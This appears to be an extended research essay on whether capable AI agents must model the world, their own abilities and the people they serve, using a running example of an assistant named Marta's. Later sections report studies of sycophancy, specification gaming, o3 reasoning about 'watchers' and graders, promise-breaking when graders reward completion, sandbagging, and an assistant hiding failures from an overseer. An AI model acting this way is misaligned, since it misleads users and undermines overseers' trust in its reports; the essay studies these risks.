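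*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version for average performance. If an agent loses little on average across a family of either-or bets, the average error in the recovered probabilities is also small, even if the agent acts at random. When some facts are hidden, the agent's bets alone are not generally enough to recover the probabilities, because an agent that always backs the likelier outcome makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. To recover them, an experimenter has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance.

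Nayebi also proves that competent agents need memory. Suppose two conversations end with the same message, "Thursday is fine", but in the second the administrator had earlier withdrawn the assistant's permission to edit the calendar. An edit has at least an 80% chance of working after the first conversation and at most a 20% chance after the second. If the assistant's memory doesn't distinguish the two, it will make the same bet in both cases and be badly wrong in one. By Nayebi's measure, it then loses at least 37.5% of the achievable success, averaged over the pair. If a fifth of the cases in an evaluation are like this, the agent's average loss is at least 7.5%, so an agent that loses less must remember more. Nayebi stresses that the requirement is relative to the tasks, so an agent need not keep track of a difference that no goal depends on.

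### Where the agent itself comes in

These theorems support the part of Carlsmith's and Cotra's argument about the wider world. An agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a great deal about what its actions do, however it was trained. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's choices contain a model of its world. They do not show that the agent plans with this model, as strategic awareness requires, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

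The agent is also not part of the world it models. In the formal set-up, the states describe the environment, and the agent is just the rule that picks actions. Marta's assistant would have to learn how often Madrid accepts an invitation, but it would not have to represent that it is a language model, that other copies of it are running or that a company trained it, since no state describes any of this.

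Its overseers, by contrast, are part of its environment. If the administrator withdraws calendar access after one careless edit in five, that rate is a transition probability, and the theorem applies to it. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change. An administrator who became stricter after each mistake would break this assumption, unless the description of the state included the administrator's current strictness.

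Extra assumptions could bring in a self-model. The states could include the agent's own permissions, memory limits and running programs, and the agent could have actions that change these and goals that depend on them. Theorem 1 would then cover how its actions affect them, for example that one command frees memory and another removes its access to a calendar. But the proof treats the agent's rule for choosing actions as fixed, so as it stands it doesn't apply to an action that leads to retraining. The agent could also predict perfectly what its commands do to a particular user account without knowing that a language model operates the account. It would have to get the general knowledge of AI that could explain the account's responses from somewhere else.

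The formal result closest to situational awareness is Nayebi's result about hidden conditions, or regimes. If the same question has opposite best answers in two regimes, an agent that does well in both must remember which one it is in, provided that its past observations differ between them. Training and use could be such regimes. Suppose the grader in training rewards the assistant for saying confidently that it has booked a room, while in use Marta checks whether the booking exists. An assistant that scores well in both settings has to keep track of which one it is in. If honest reports score best in both, it doesn't have to, so developers can remove this particular reason for a model to tell training from use by rewarding the same behaviour in both. Even where the reason exists, the agent only has to track the difference in what succeeds, which it could do without ever forming the thought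 "I am an AI in training".

### Shutdown and power

In these theorems, an outcome is rare if it seldom follows a given action in a given state, however often the agent takes that action. An agent may therefore know about shutdown or gains in power even if such events seldom happen. Suppose Marta's assistant could use an administrator's password and would almost certainly gain control of the company's systems if it did. That outcome is not rare in this sense, even if the assistant has never used the password.

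The original theorem assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it excludes permanent shutdown, however likely, but allows a pause followed by a restart. In the worked example, the agent must have learned of the danger if the administrator pauses it after every second careless edit, but need not have if each careless edit carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pause. The theorem also covers only reversible gains in power, such as a permission that the administrator can grant and take back, and not locking everyone else out for good. Nayebi's results for partly hidden environments don't assume reversibility, so they would cover bets on whether a sequence of actions ends in permanent shutdown, if the evaluation included such bets.

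The competence requirement limits the argument more than rarity does. Theorem 1 implies that an agent knows what using the administrator's password would lead to only if the agent already does well on goals that involve using it. Cotra's imaginary Alex, which can do frontier science alone, could plausibly meet that condition. But an agent that can gain power whenever someone asks it to obviously knows something about gaining power, so the theorem mainly makes that conclusion more precise. An assistant that is competent only at scheduling has to know how calendars, rooms and colleagues respond to its actions. If it also knows what controlling the company's systems would lead to, it must have learned that from something other than scheduling, such as its pretraining text.

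## Why an agent needs a model of its own abilities

The theorems about world models treat the agent as a rule outside its world. A working assistant cannot leave itself out so easily, because whether it should take on a job depends on how likely it is to succeed, and that depends on its own abilities as well as on the job.

### Decisions that depend on self-knowledge

Suppose Marta asks her AI assistant to organise a two-day meeting for sixty people from five offices. The assistant has to decide whether to accept the job or tell her that someone else should do it. If it accepts, it will have to choose between guessing and asking her about details such as whether staff in the Madrid office would travel on a Sunday. To know when to ask, it has to notice which of its beliefs are guesses.

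The assistant's choice of tools also depends on its abilities. It could add up the hotel costs itself, and using a spreadsheet is worth the extra step only if its own arithmetic is unreliable. It may also be able to give parts of the job to subagents, which are copies of itself or other models. Paying for a stronger model makes sense for the parts it would probably get wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success as it works, and hands the task to a stronger model once that looks like the better choice. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated.

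A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the assistant opens all 400 emails about the meeting, it may have no room left to write the plan, so it has to predict how much text each part of the job will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested a related skill by asking coding agents, before they started a task, how many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) they would use. Their predictions correlated only modestly with actual use and were consistently too low.

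Finally, the assistant has to decide which results to check. Checking everything could double the work, so it should concentrate on the kinds of mistake it tends to make. It can do all this with a fairly accurate idea of what it can and cannot do, even if it doesn't know its own name or can't recognise a test.

### What a wrong estimate costs

DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the choice between attempting a task and escalating it, which means handing it to a person. Escalating costs the person some work. An attempt costs nothing if it succeeds, but a failure costs more than escalating would have. An agent with accurate estimates keeps the expected cost lowest by escalating whenever its chance of success is below

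1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of failure)

Suppose Marta needs 10 minutes to reschedule a meeting herself and 40 minutes to repair a failed attempt by her assistant. The assistant should then escalate if its chance of success is below 75%. For one awkward meeting, its true chance is 60%, so an attempt would take an average of 0.4 × 40 = 16 minutes of Marta's time. A calibrated assistant escalates, and she spends 10 minutes. An overconfident assistant that puts its chance at 85% expects an attempt to take only 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes of her time, so it goes ahead. Because of the bad estimate, Marta spends an average of 6 more minutes than if it had escalated.

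The same overconfidence does no harm on jobs the assistant should attempt anyway. Suppose Marta has 100 jobs, and the assistant has a 90% chance of success on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 30% on 20.

| What the assistant knows or does | Jobs it attempts | Expected cost to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates every job accurately | The 50 easy ones | 700 minutes |
| Overestimates every job by 25 points, up to 100% | The 50 easy and 30 medium ones | 880 minutes |
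| Knows only its average success rate, 69% | None | 1,000 minutes |
| Attempts everything | All 100 | 1,240 minutes |

The assistant that knows only its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, since it estimates 69% for every job and would succeed on 69% of them. It still does worse than the overconfident assistant because it can't tell easy jobs from hard ones. Marta could correct the overconfident assistant's estimates by subtracting 25 points, but no such correction would help the other assistant.

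Researchers therefore measure discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, separately from calibration. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the agent gave a higher estimated chance of success to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

### How well models predict their own success

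*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that language models could learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly. More recent studies have examined whether models can also predict which practical tasks they will complete successfully.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Within the Llama and GPT families, the more capable models were no better at this, while the Claude models did seem to be improving.

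In a second experiment, the models received nine work offers in a row. Each offer paid $1 if the model accepted and solved a coding task, and cost it $1 if it accepted and failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but hardly changed its behaviour, and it earned roughly nothing. All the models chose fairly rationally given their estimates of their chances of success, so the main problem was the estimates.

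Longer tasks gave similar results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One copy of a model wrote the fix, and another copy estimated the chance of success, before the work began or after seeing the fix.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after seeing the fix | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing the fix |
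|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before they saw the fix, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking fix raises the model's confidence. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance.

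The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs made all three models less overconfident. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence equally for good and bad fixes, and rescaling its original estimates gave much better calibration. Rescaling can't improve discrimination, so GPT-5.2-Codex would still have trouble telling which of its fixes were wrong.

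An agent can also misjudge its chances of success by failing to notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. Most frontier agents did not ask, formed wrong beliefs and delivered plausible but incorrect work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites usage data in which agents escalated only 1% to 3% of the time. Such a low rate would make sense if the agents nearly always succeeded or their failures cost little.

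Evidence is mixed on whether better models assess their own abilities more accurately. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models without asking them for estimates. The models could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate, and he checked whether they handed over the questions they had previously got wrong. He also controlled for clues such as question length. Newer models did better, but the effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 out of a possible 1.

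*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tests whether models can predict features of their own responses. The best model reached only 63% when predicting which words it would associate with a given word, where guessing gives 50%. In another test, models ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, answered 88.2% of the exam questions correctly, against 80.1% for comparable models without this step. But they were no better at predicting which questions they would find harder, ordering 68.3% of pairs correctly, against 68.7% for the others.

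### Whether a model knows itself from the inside

An agent could learn what it is good at the way an outsider would, from its record and from general facts about language models. It might also have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same evidence about its behaviour would lack. If it has no such access, an outside system could predict the agent's abilities just as well.

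Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained a model to predict its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a number it gave would be even, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. But before the training, models predicted themselves only about as well as always guessing the most common answer would, and even afterwards they struggled to predict longer outputs such as stories.

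Later studies disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in a similar way and found that each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether models have private signals of their own correctness. It trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. For mathematical reasoning, the other model's activity worked about as well, so these predictions may depend more on how hard a problem is than on information found only in the model being tested.

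Models seem to recognise their own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is how uncertain they are about the next word. After post-training, entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own responses than when they processed text they had not generated. The effect was essentially absent in the smallest models, grew with size, and did not appear in a model that had only been pretrained. One cause may be that a model's own words are more predictable to it. An agent could perhaps use this difference to notice that someone had altered its notes, but recognising text as its own would not show that the text was correct.

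Training can give models much more direct knowledge of their internal workings. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) worked mainly with a model whose layers each contain 32 small networks called experts, a few of which process each token. He trained the model to report which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing and 19% for a table of the most common answers. It also learned to report how uncertain its next-word predictions were, but it failed on some other questions, such as what share of the work went to the leading expert.

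This knowledge did not make the model more capable. After one full course of training on questions about its experts, its score on a set of school maths problems went from 83.9% to 83.6%, and its score on a harder set fell from 87.8% to 77.0%. Another model lost almost 30 points on the school problems after a different version of the training. Geiping blames these losses on training settings he had not tuned enough, and most of the other changes were small. On self-prediction tests like those of Binder and colleagues, his main model scored 41.3% before the training and between 38.4% and 44.5% after different versions of it. So a model can learn to report which of its parts are active without getting much better at predicting what it will do.

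### Whether competence requires this knowledge

If models get better at difficult work but remain poor judges of their own success, that work does not require accurate self-assessment. The coding results fit this conclusion. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35 of the 100 software tasks, although it could barely tell its good fixes from its bad ones.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, because they changed a model's self-assessment and measured the effect on its ability. They had models attempt each question five times, then trained them to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question themselves or pass it to a stronger system. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's score for making the right choice on maths questions rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, while it solved about as many problems as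 before. Models trained simply to copy the correct choice kept, on average, only about a third of their original ability in maths and a fifth in science.

The self-knowledge was useful even though it did not make Qwen3-4B better at maths, because the model could hand off the questions it would get wrong. Marta cares about the overall result, so an assistant that knows when to escalate is better for her even if it is no better at rescheduling.

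Ordinary benchmarks tend to miss this benefit. If a score counts only completed tasks, a failed attempt scores the same as giving up, so the best policy is always to try. Training on such a score does little to teach a model when it will fail. Carlsmith and Cotra's argument that training strengthens whatever improves performance therefore applies to this kind of self-knowledge only if the score penalises failed attempts.

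People or other software could also provide the estimate. DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use a stated accuracy figure for each kind of case to work out the expected cost of acting. With the figure, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task it had not trained on. Without it, the model was right only about 84% of the time. Marta's company could record how often the assistant succeeds at each kind of job and give it the relevant figure. This would help less with unusual jobs, which would have no record.

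### Longer tasks

Those who think capable agents need a model of their own abilities can reply that agents have managed with poor self-assessment only because their tasks have been short. Long tasks take more resources to attempt, and small misjudgements about each step can add up.

Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Marta's assistant has a 97% chance of getting each step right but believes the chance is 99%. Its true chance of finishing the job is about 54%, but it estimates about 82%. If Marta would need one hour to do the job herself and four hours to repair a failure, the assistant should still escalate whenever its chance of success is below 75%. It goes ahead instead, and Marta loses about 50 minutes on average, compared with 6 in the earlier example. With 50 such steps, even its overconfident estimate would fall to about 61%, and it would rightly escalate.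 Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous in jobs that are long enough for errors to build up but short enough to look safe to the assistant.

The calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake before the end. If the assistant can test each step, it doesn't have to predict the whole job in advance. Software often comes with such tests, but a negotiation or a hiring decision usually doesn't, so the assistant has to judge its own progress. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after every action on a long coding task, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

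Longer tasks therefore make self-assessment more valuable and would give developers a stronger reason to train for it, though an agent doesn't necessarily have to do it alone. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested came out before February 2026, and later ones may already be better.

Better self-assessment could also make an agent more dangerous, because an agent considering whether to evade its overseers would have to estimate its chance of getting away with it. Barkan and colleagues think overconfidence currently limits some of these risks. For example, an AI trying to hide its abilities by aiming for a particular low test score would probably miss that score by a noticeable margin. They warn that calibration could improve quickly. Yang and colleagues found that the self-assessment their models learned carried over to other subjects, so training an assistant to know when to hand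 work back to Marta might also make it better at judging whether it could deceive her.

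## Why an assistant needs a model of the people it serves and answers to

An assistant that assesses itself well knows whether it can do a job, but it first has to work out what the job is, and people rarely spell that out. Suppose Marta writes to her assistant, "Can you sort out Thursday before Priya sees it?" She doesn't mention that Priya is the finance director or that Thursday's budget meeting clashes with a client call. The assistant has to fill in these gaps, mostly with guesses about Marta.

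| What the message leaves out | What the assistant infers about Marta | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| What "Thursday" means | She has just had the calendar open, so she probably means the clash | Works on the meeting and leaves Thursday's train tickets alone |
| Her purpose | She doesn't want to look disorganised in front of Priya | Fixes the clash without writing to all twelve attendees about a mistake |
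| What she knows | She hasn't noticed that the Madrid office closes on Friday | Rules out Friday and tells her why |
| Her authority | She runs the budget meeting, but a colleague runs the client call | Moves the meeting and leaves the call where it is |
| Her likely reaction | She dislikes questions in the evening, but would dislike a wrong guess more | Asks one question before she goes home |

Even with the same wording, a different guess about Marta's purpose would change the job completely. If the thing on Thursday were an expenses claim that Priya was due to audit, Marta might be asking the assistant to hide something, and it ought to hesitate.

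### Keeping track of what other people believe

To warn Marta about Madrid, the assistant has to separate what she believes from what is true. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief tasks. In a typical one, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and then his mother moves it to a drawer. A child who says the boy will look for it in the drawer has not yet distinguished the boy's beliefs from her own.

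Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave eleven language models 40 tasks of this kind in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). A model got credit for a task only if it solved all eight versions, including closely matched ones in which the person's belief was true. The oldest models solved none, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman of Harvard had already raised an objection in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). When he made a mislabelled bag transparent, so that its contents were visible, GPT-3.5 still answered that a person looking at it would believe the label. He took this as a sign that the model was matching the pattern of a familiar story. Kosinski's matched versions guard against some of these shortcuts, but no finite set of variations can rule out all of them.

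Later work has mostly asked whether models can use what they infer about people. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues gave models stories about people who lacked some fact, such as a shopper holding a closed tin of mouldy crisps. Models usually recognised that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would pay for the tin. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish predicting what someone will do from adapting to that person over repeated interactions. The models they tested could predict well and still struggle to adapt, even to partners who behaved very simply. Whether or not this counts as understanding, an assistant that can describe Marta's habits when asked but doesn't adapt to them isn't much help to her.

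Models can also infer a lot about the person they are talking to. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, and the best model reached 85% accuracy. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues found that the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model encoded its user's apparent age, gender, education and social class. Altering this activity changed the model's answers, so the model was using these inferences even though nobody had asked it to make them.

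### Noticing what is missing

An assistant also has to notice when a request leaves out something important. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why this is hard by comparing ambiguous requests with underspecified ones. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings, so a careful reader can spot them. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but lacks something needed to solve it, and nothing in the text marks the gap. The user usually doesn't know what the model lacks, and the model can fill in a value without mentioning it.

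*AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred different parts of agents' tasks and measured the effects. Without a clear goal, agents completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks, partly because some stopped to ask. Without clear context, they used about 66,600 more tokens on average. Without clear constraints, meaning the rules the work had to follow, they finished almost as often, but their compliance with those rules fell by 73 points. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since agents can't follow rules they have no way of guessing. But the result would still be bad for Marta, who would get a finished job and no sign that anything was wrong with it.

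Agents do not seem to notice reliably when a question leaves out information they need. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave incomplete questions to research agents, which search for sources and write reports. Each agent's most common response was to answer without recognising that anything was missing. When agents did recognise a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Some of the unnoticed gaps may have been small enough to fill with a sensible guess.

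Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more, because some questions returned irrelevant or unusable information. According to *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little. Both studies used simulated users, so they don't account for people getting tired of questions. To choose a good question, an agent has to estimate what the user knows and which answers would change the work.

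### How ratings reward predicting the rater

Understanding Marta helps an assistant serve her, and the usual training methods also reward it for predicting what she will approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a scoring system called a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. An answer scores well if it resembles the ones raters chose, whether they chose those because they were right or because they were pleasing.

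Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training on raters' comparisons affects sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. In the standard model of these comparisons, the probability that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. If raters prefer an answer with probability p, its score minus the other's is ln(p / (1 − p)). Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to one, where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

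For example, Marta says the quarter ends on Thursday, but it ends on Friday. Before this training, the assistant agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, so the difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise by half and the assistant agrees 39% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 76% of the time, so the raters' mild preference for agreement has made agreeing its usual behaviour.

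Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement correlates with high scores among the answers the model already gives. The effect nearly disappears if the model already corrects the user's mistake almost every time, because there are few agreeing answers to strengthen. To see how often the condition holds, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

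Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, training should produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In Marta's case it is 0.41, which cancels the difference in score. To apply the penalty, developers would need software that reliably detects agreement with a false claim, and training might produce agreeing answers that the software misses.

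This mechanism can work without the assistant knowing that raters exist. The assistant has to recognise Marta's opinion to agree with it, but training could teach it to agree without teaching it why agreement is rewarded. Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that a model has learned what gets approval, but weaker evidence that it represents an evaluator.

### Flattery in numbers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model endorses what the user has done or plans to do. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts were Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, and in every case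 the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The human judgments used for comparison came from Reddit voters and advice columnists, so they reflect mostly American norms. Newer models may also behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read about imaginary conflicts.

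Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a 2025 preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the model for flattery. If Marta asks whether her sharp email to Madrid was fair, she may well rate the flattering answer higher, though it helps her less.

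Cotra predicted in 2022 that a capable enough model would knowingly exploit this gap, and called the behaviour "playing the training game". She asked readers to imagine the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s. If the AI worked out that the earth goes round the sun, it would get more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. More careful raters would catch more mistakes, but the model could still gain reward from the ones they missed.

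### Models that reason about their graders

Much recent training uses automated graders, such as tests that check whether a program works. Flattery doesn't affect these graders, but a model can still gain by working out what they check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made models, on average, exploit flaws in a task's scoring more often in all but one of the paper's evaluations.

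Some models also reason openly about how people grade or monitor them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI found that metagaming became more frequent during one stretch of training for its o3 model, even in settings where the model's reasoning did not get longer. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it. Later training to make the model behave well did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the share of runs with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use, and OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

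Whether a model mentions its grader may not show whether its beliefs about the grader affect what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

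A version of o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had undergone safety training, so the released o3 might have acted differently. Højmark and colleagues tested only coding tasks, and they warn that a model may care about graders in one setting and not in another.

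Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that its model Claude Fable 5 kept track of how easy each training environment was to cheat, sometimes without saying so. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

People who accept these results still disagree about what training has produced. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. For instance, models tend to make unfinished work look successful, and they keep doing so for users who plainly hate it. A system trying to please its judge would stop. A researcher who works on metagaming replied that the o3 experiment shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The post's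 writer already agreed with that, but regards most of the annoying behaviour in everyday use as habit.

A developer can train away a habit by penalising it wherever it appears, but penalising a model that pursues approval may only teach it to avoid the penalised behaviour while someone is grading.

### Whether understanding the user can come without outwitting the overseer

Some evidence suggests that developers could train a model to understand the people it serves without making it focus more on its grader. In the o3 experiments, models became more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences during training, but how they weighed users against OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little. Reward-based training can therefore strengthen attention to the grader specifically, which developers can measure and try to reduce. One commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that complicated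 graders and realistic tasks already help, since a model that can't work out exactly what the grader checks may do best by doing what the user wants.

The argument against modelling Marta is that she is both the user and an overseer. The assistant serves her well by knowing what she notices, what she overlooks and what annoys her, and it would need the same knowledge to hide something from her. Højmark and colleagues expect any capably trained model to represent the user, the grader and the developer, and to do so more precisely as it becomes more capable. Training also has trouble favouring an honest assistant, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, an assistant that cares about the work behaves the same as one that cares about the grade and gets the same score. Some researchers would avoid the problem by building AI without models of humans, but an assistant like Marta's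 could hardly do its job without them.

The knowledge that helps such an assistant inform its overseer probably can't be separated from the knowledge that would help it mislead her. Training can still discourage the misleading use, at least in part, because an overseer becomes an obstacle only to a system that gains something by getting round her. If the assistant knows that Marta reads the summary and never opens the log, it can report a failed booking in the first line of the summary or leave it for the log. Its choice will depend partly on whether leaving bad news out of summaries earned a higher score in training.

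## How training text tells a model about itself

A model learns most of what it knows about AI in pretraining, before it has any users. Its training text comes from much of the public internet, and a good deal of it is about systems like the model itself. The text about AI includes research papers on how to train language models, the code that trains them, the documentation companies publish with each release, news stories, science fiction, forum arguments about whether AI will turn against people, and conversations with earlier chatbots that users have posted.

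Few researchers have measured how much training text is about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a blocklist over 500 billion tokens of web text and flagged 9.30% of it. The list caught general discussion of AI as well as unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human beings, including fictional ones such as the computer HAL 9000. It also flagged whole documents, so the figure includes text on other subjects. But even if only a tenth of the flagged text was about AI, that would be more than 4 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 books.

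### Why prediction rewards learning about AI

A model learns about AI for the same reason it learns about French cooking: its training text covers the subject, and learning about the subject helps it predict that text. A model that has learned how developers use human ratings will better predict the next word in a paper on that practice, and one that has learned what each step of a training program does will better predict the program's code.

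How much a model can learn about itself from training text depends on its data cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists the cutoffs of 13 models. The Pythia models stop in September 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Llama 3.1 stops in December 2023, after a year in which people wrote a great deal about ChatGPT and posted many of its answers online. Later models are therefore trained on far more text about their predecessors than earlier models were.

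Language models read almost nothing about themselves in pretraining, because most of what people write about a model appears after its release. A model that guessed its identity from pretraining text alone would probably name an older, more famous model.

### From "such models exist" to "I am one"

The text also doesn't indicate which of the things it describes is the reader. In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith addresses a sentence to whatever is trying to predict that sentence's next token, and tells this reader that it is a language model being trained at OpenAI, on a particular server in a particular cloud. He thinks the sentence will plausibly end up in some training set, but he isn't sure what any model should conclude from it. He made up the details, and a model being trained at Google would be wrong if it believed them. The reader can safely conclude only that it is a language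 model, and to do so it has to take "you" as referring to itself, though it is trained only to predict the words that follow.

Carlsmith doubts that next-word prediction gives a model much reason to acquire self-locating knowledge, which Berglund and colleagues require in their definition of situational awareness. In an appendix they call speculative, Berglund and colleagues suggest how it might. Suppose the developers delete any document whose first 2,000 tokens match those of another, and a paper describing this rule ends up in the training text. If a new document has matched an old one for 1,999 tokens, its next token must differ from the old one's. A model can use the rule to predict this only if it treats the paper as a description of the text it is reading. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model might first learn the same pattern from many examples, so the paper would add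 nothing.

They also suggest that a model may predict text written by similar models more easily if it consults its own tendencies. A model might come to represent itself as a language model even if this never improved its predictions. Most of its training documents come from American websites of the 2020s, a tiny fraction of everything people have written, and the simplest explanation for this narrow selection is that it is a language model.

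Nobody has shown that any of these routes works in practice. Berglund and colleagues thought that models of GPT-3's level had at most weak situational awareness before post-training. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models reacted differently to their own writing only after post-training, which also suggests that pretraining alone teaches a model little about itself.

### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues tested out-of-context reasoning, an ability they thought situational awareness required, rather than situational awareness itself. Out-of-context reasoning means using a fact learned in training that appears nowhere in the current prompt. A model would need this ability to pass a safety test by using what it learned in training from a paper about the test.

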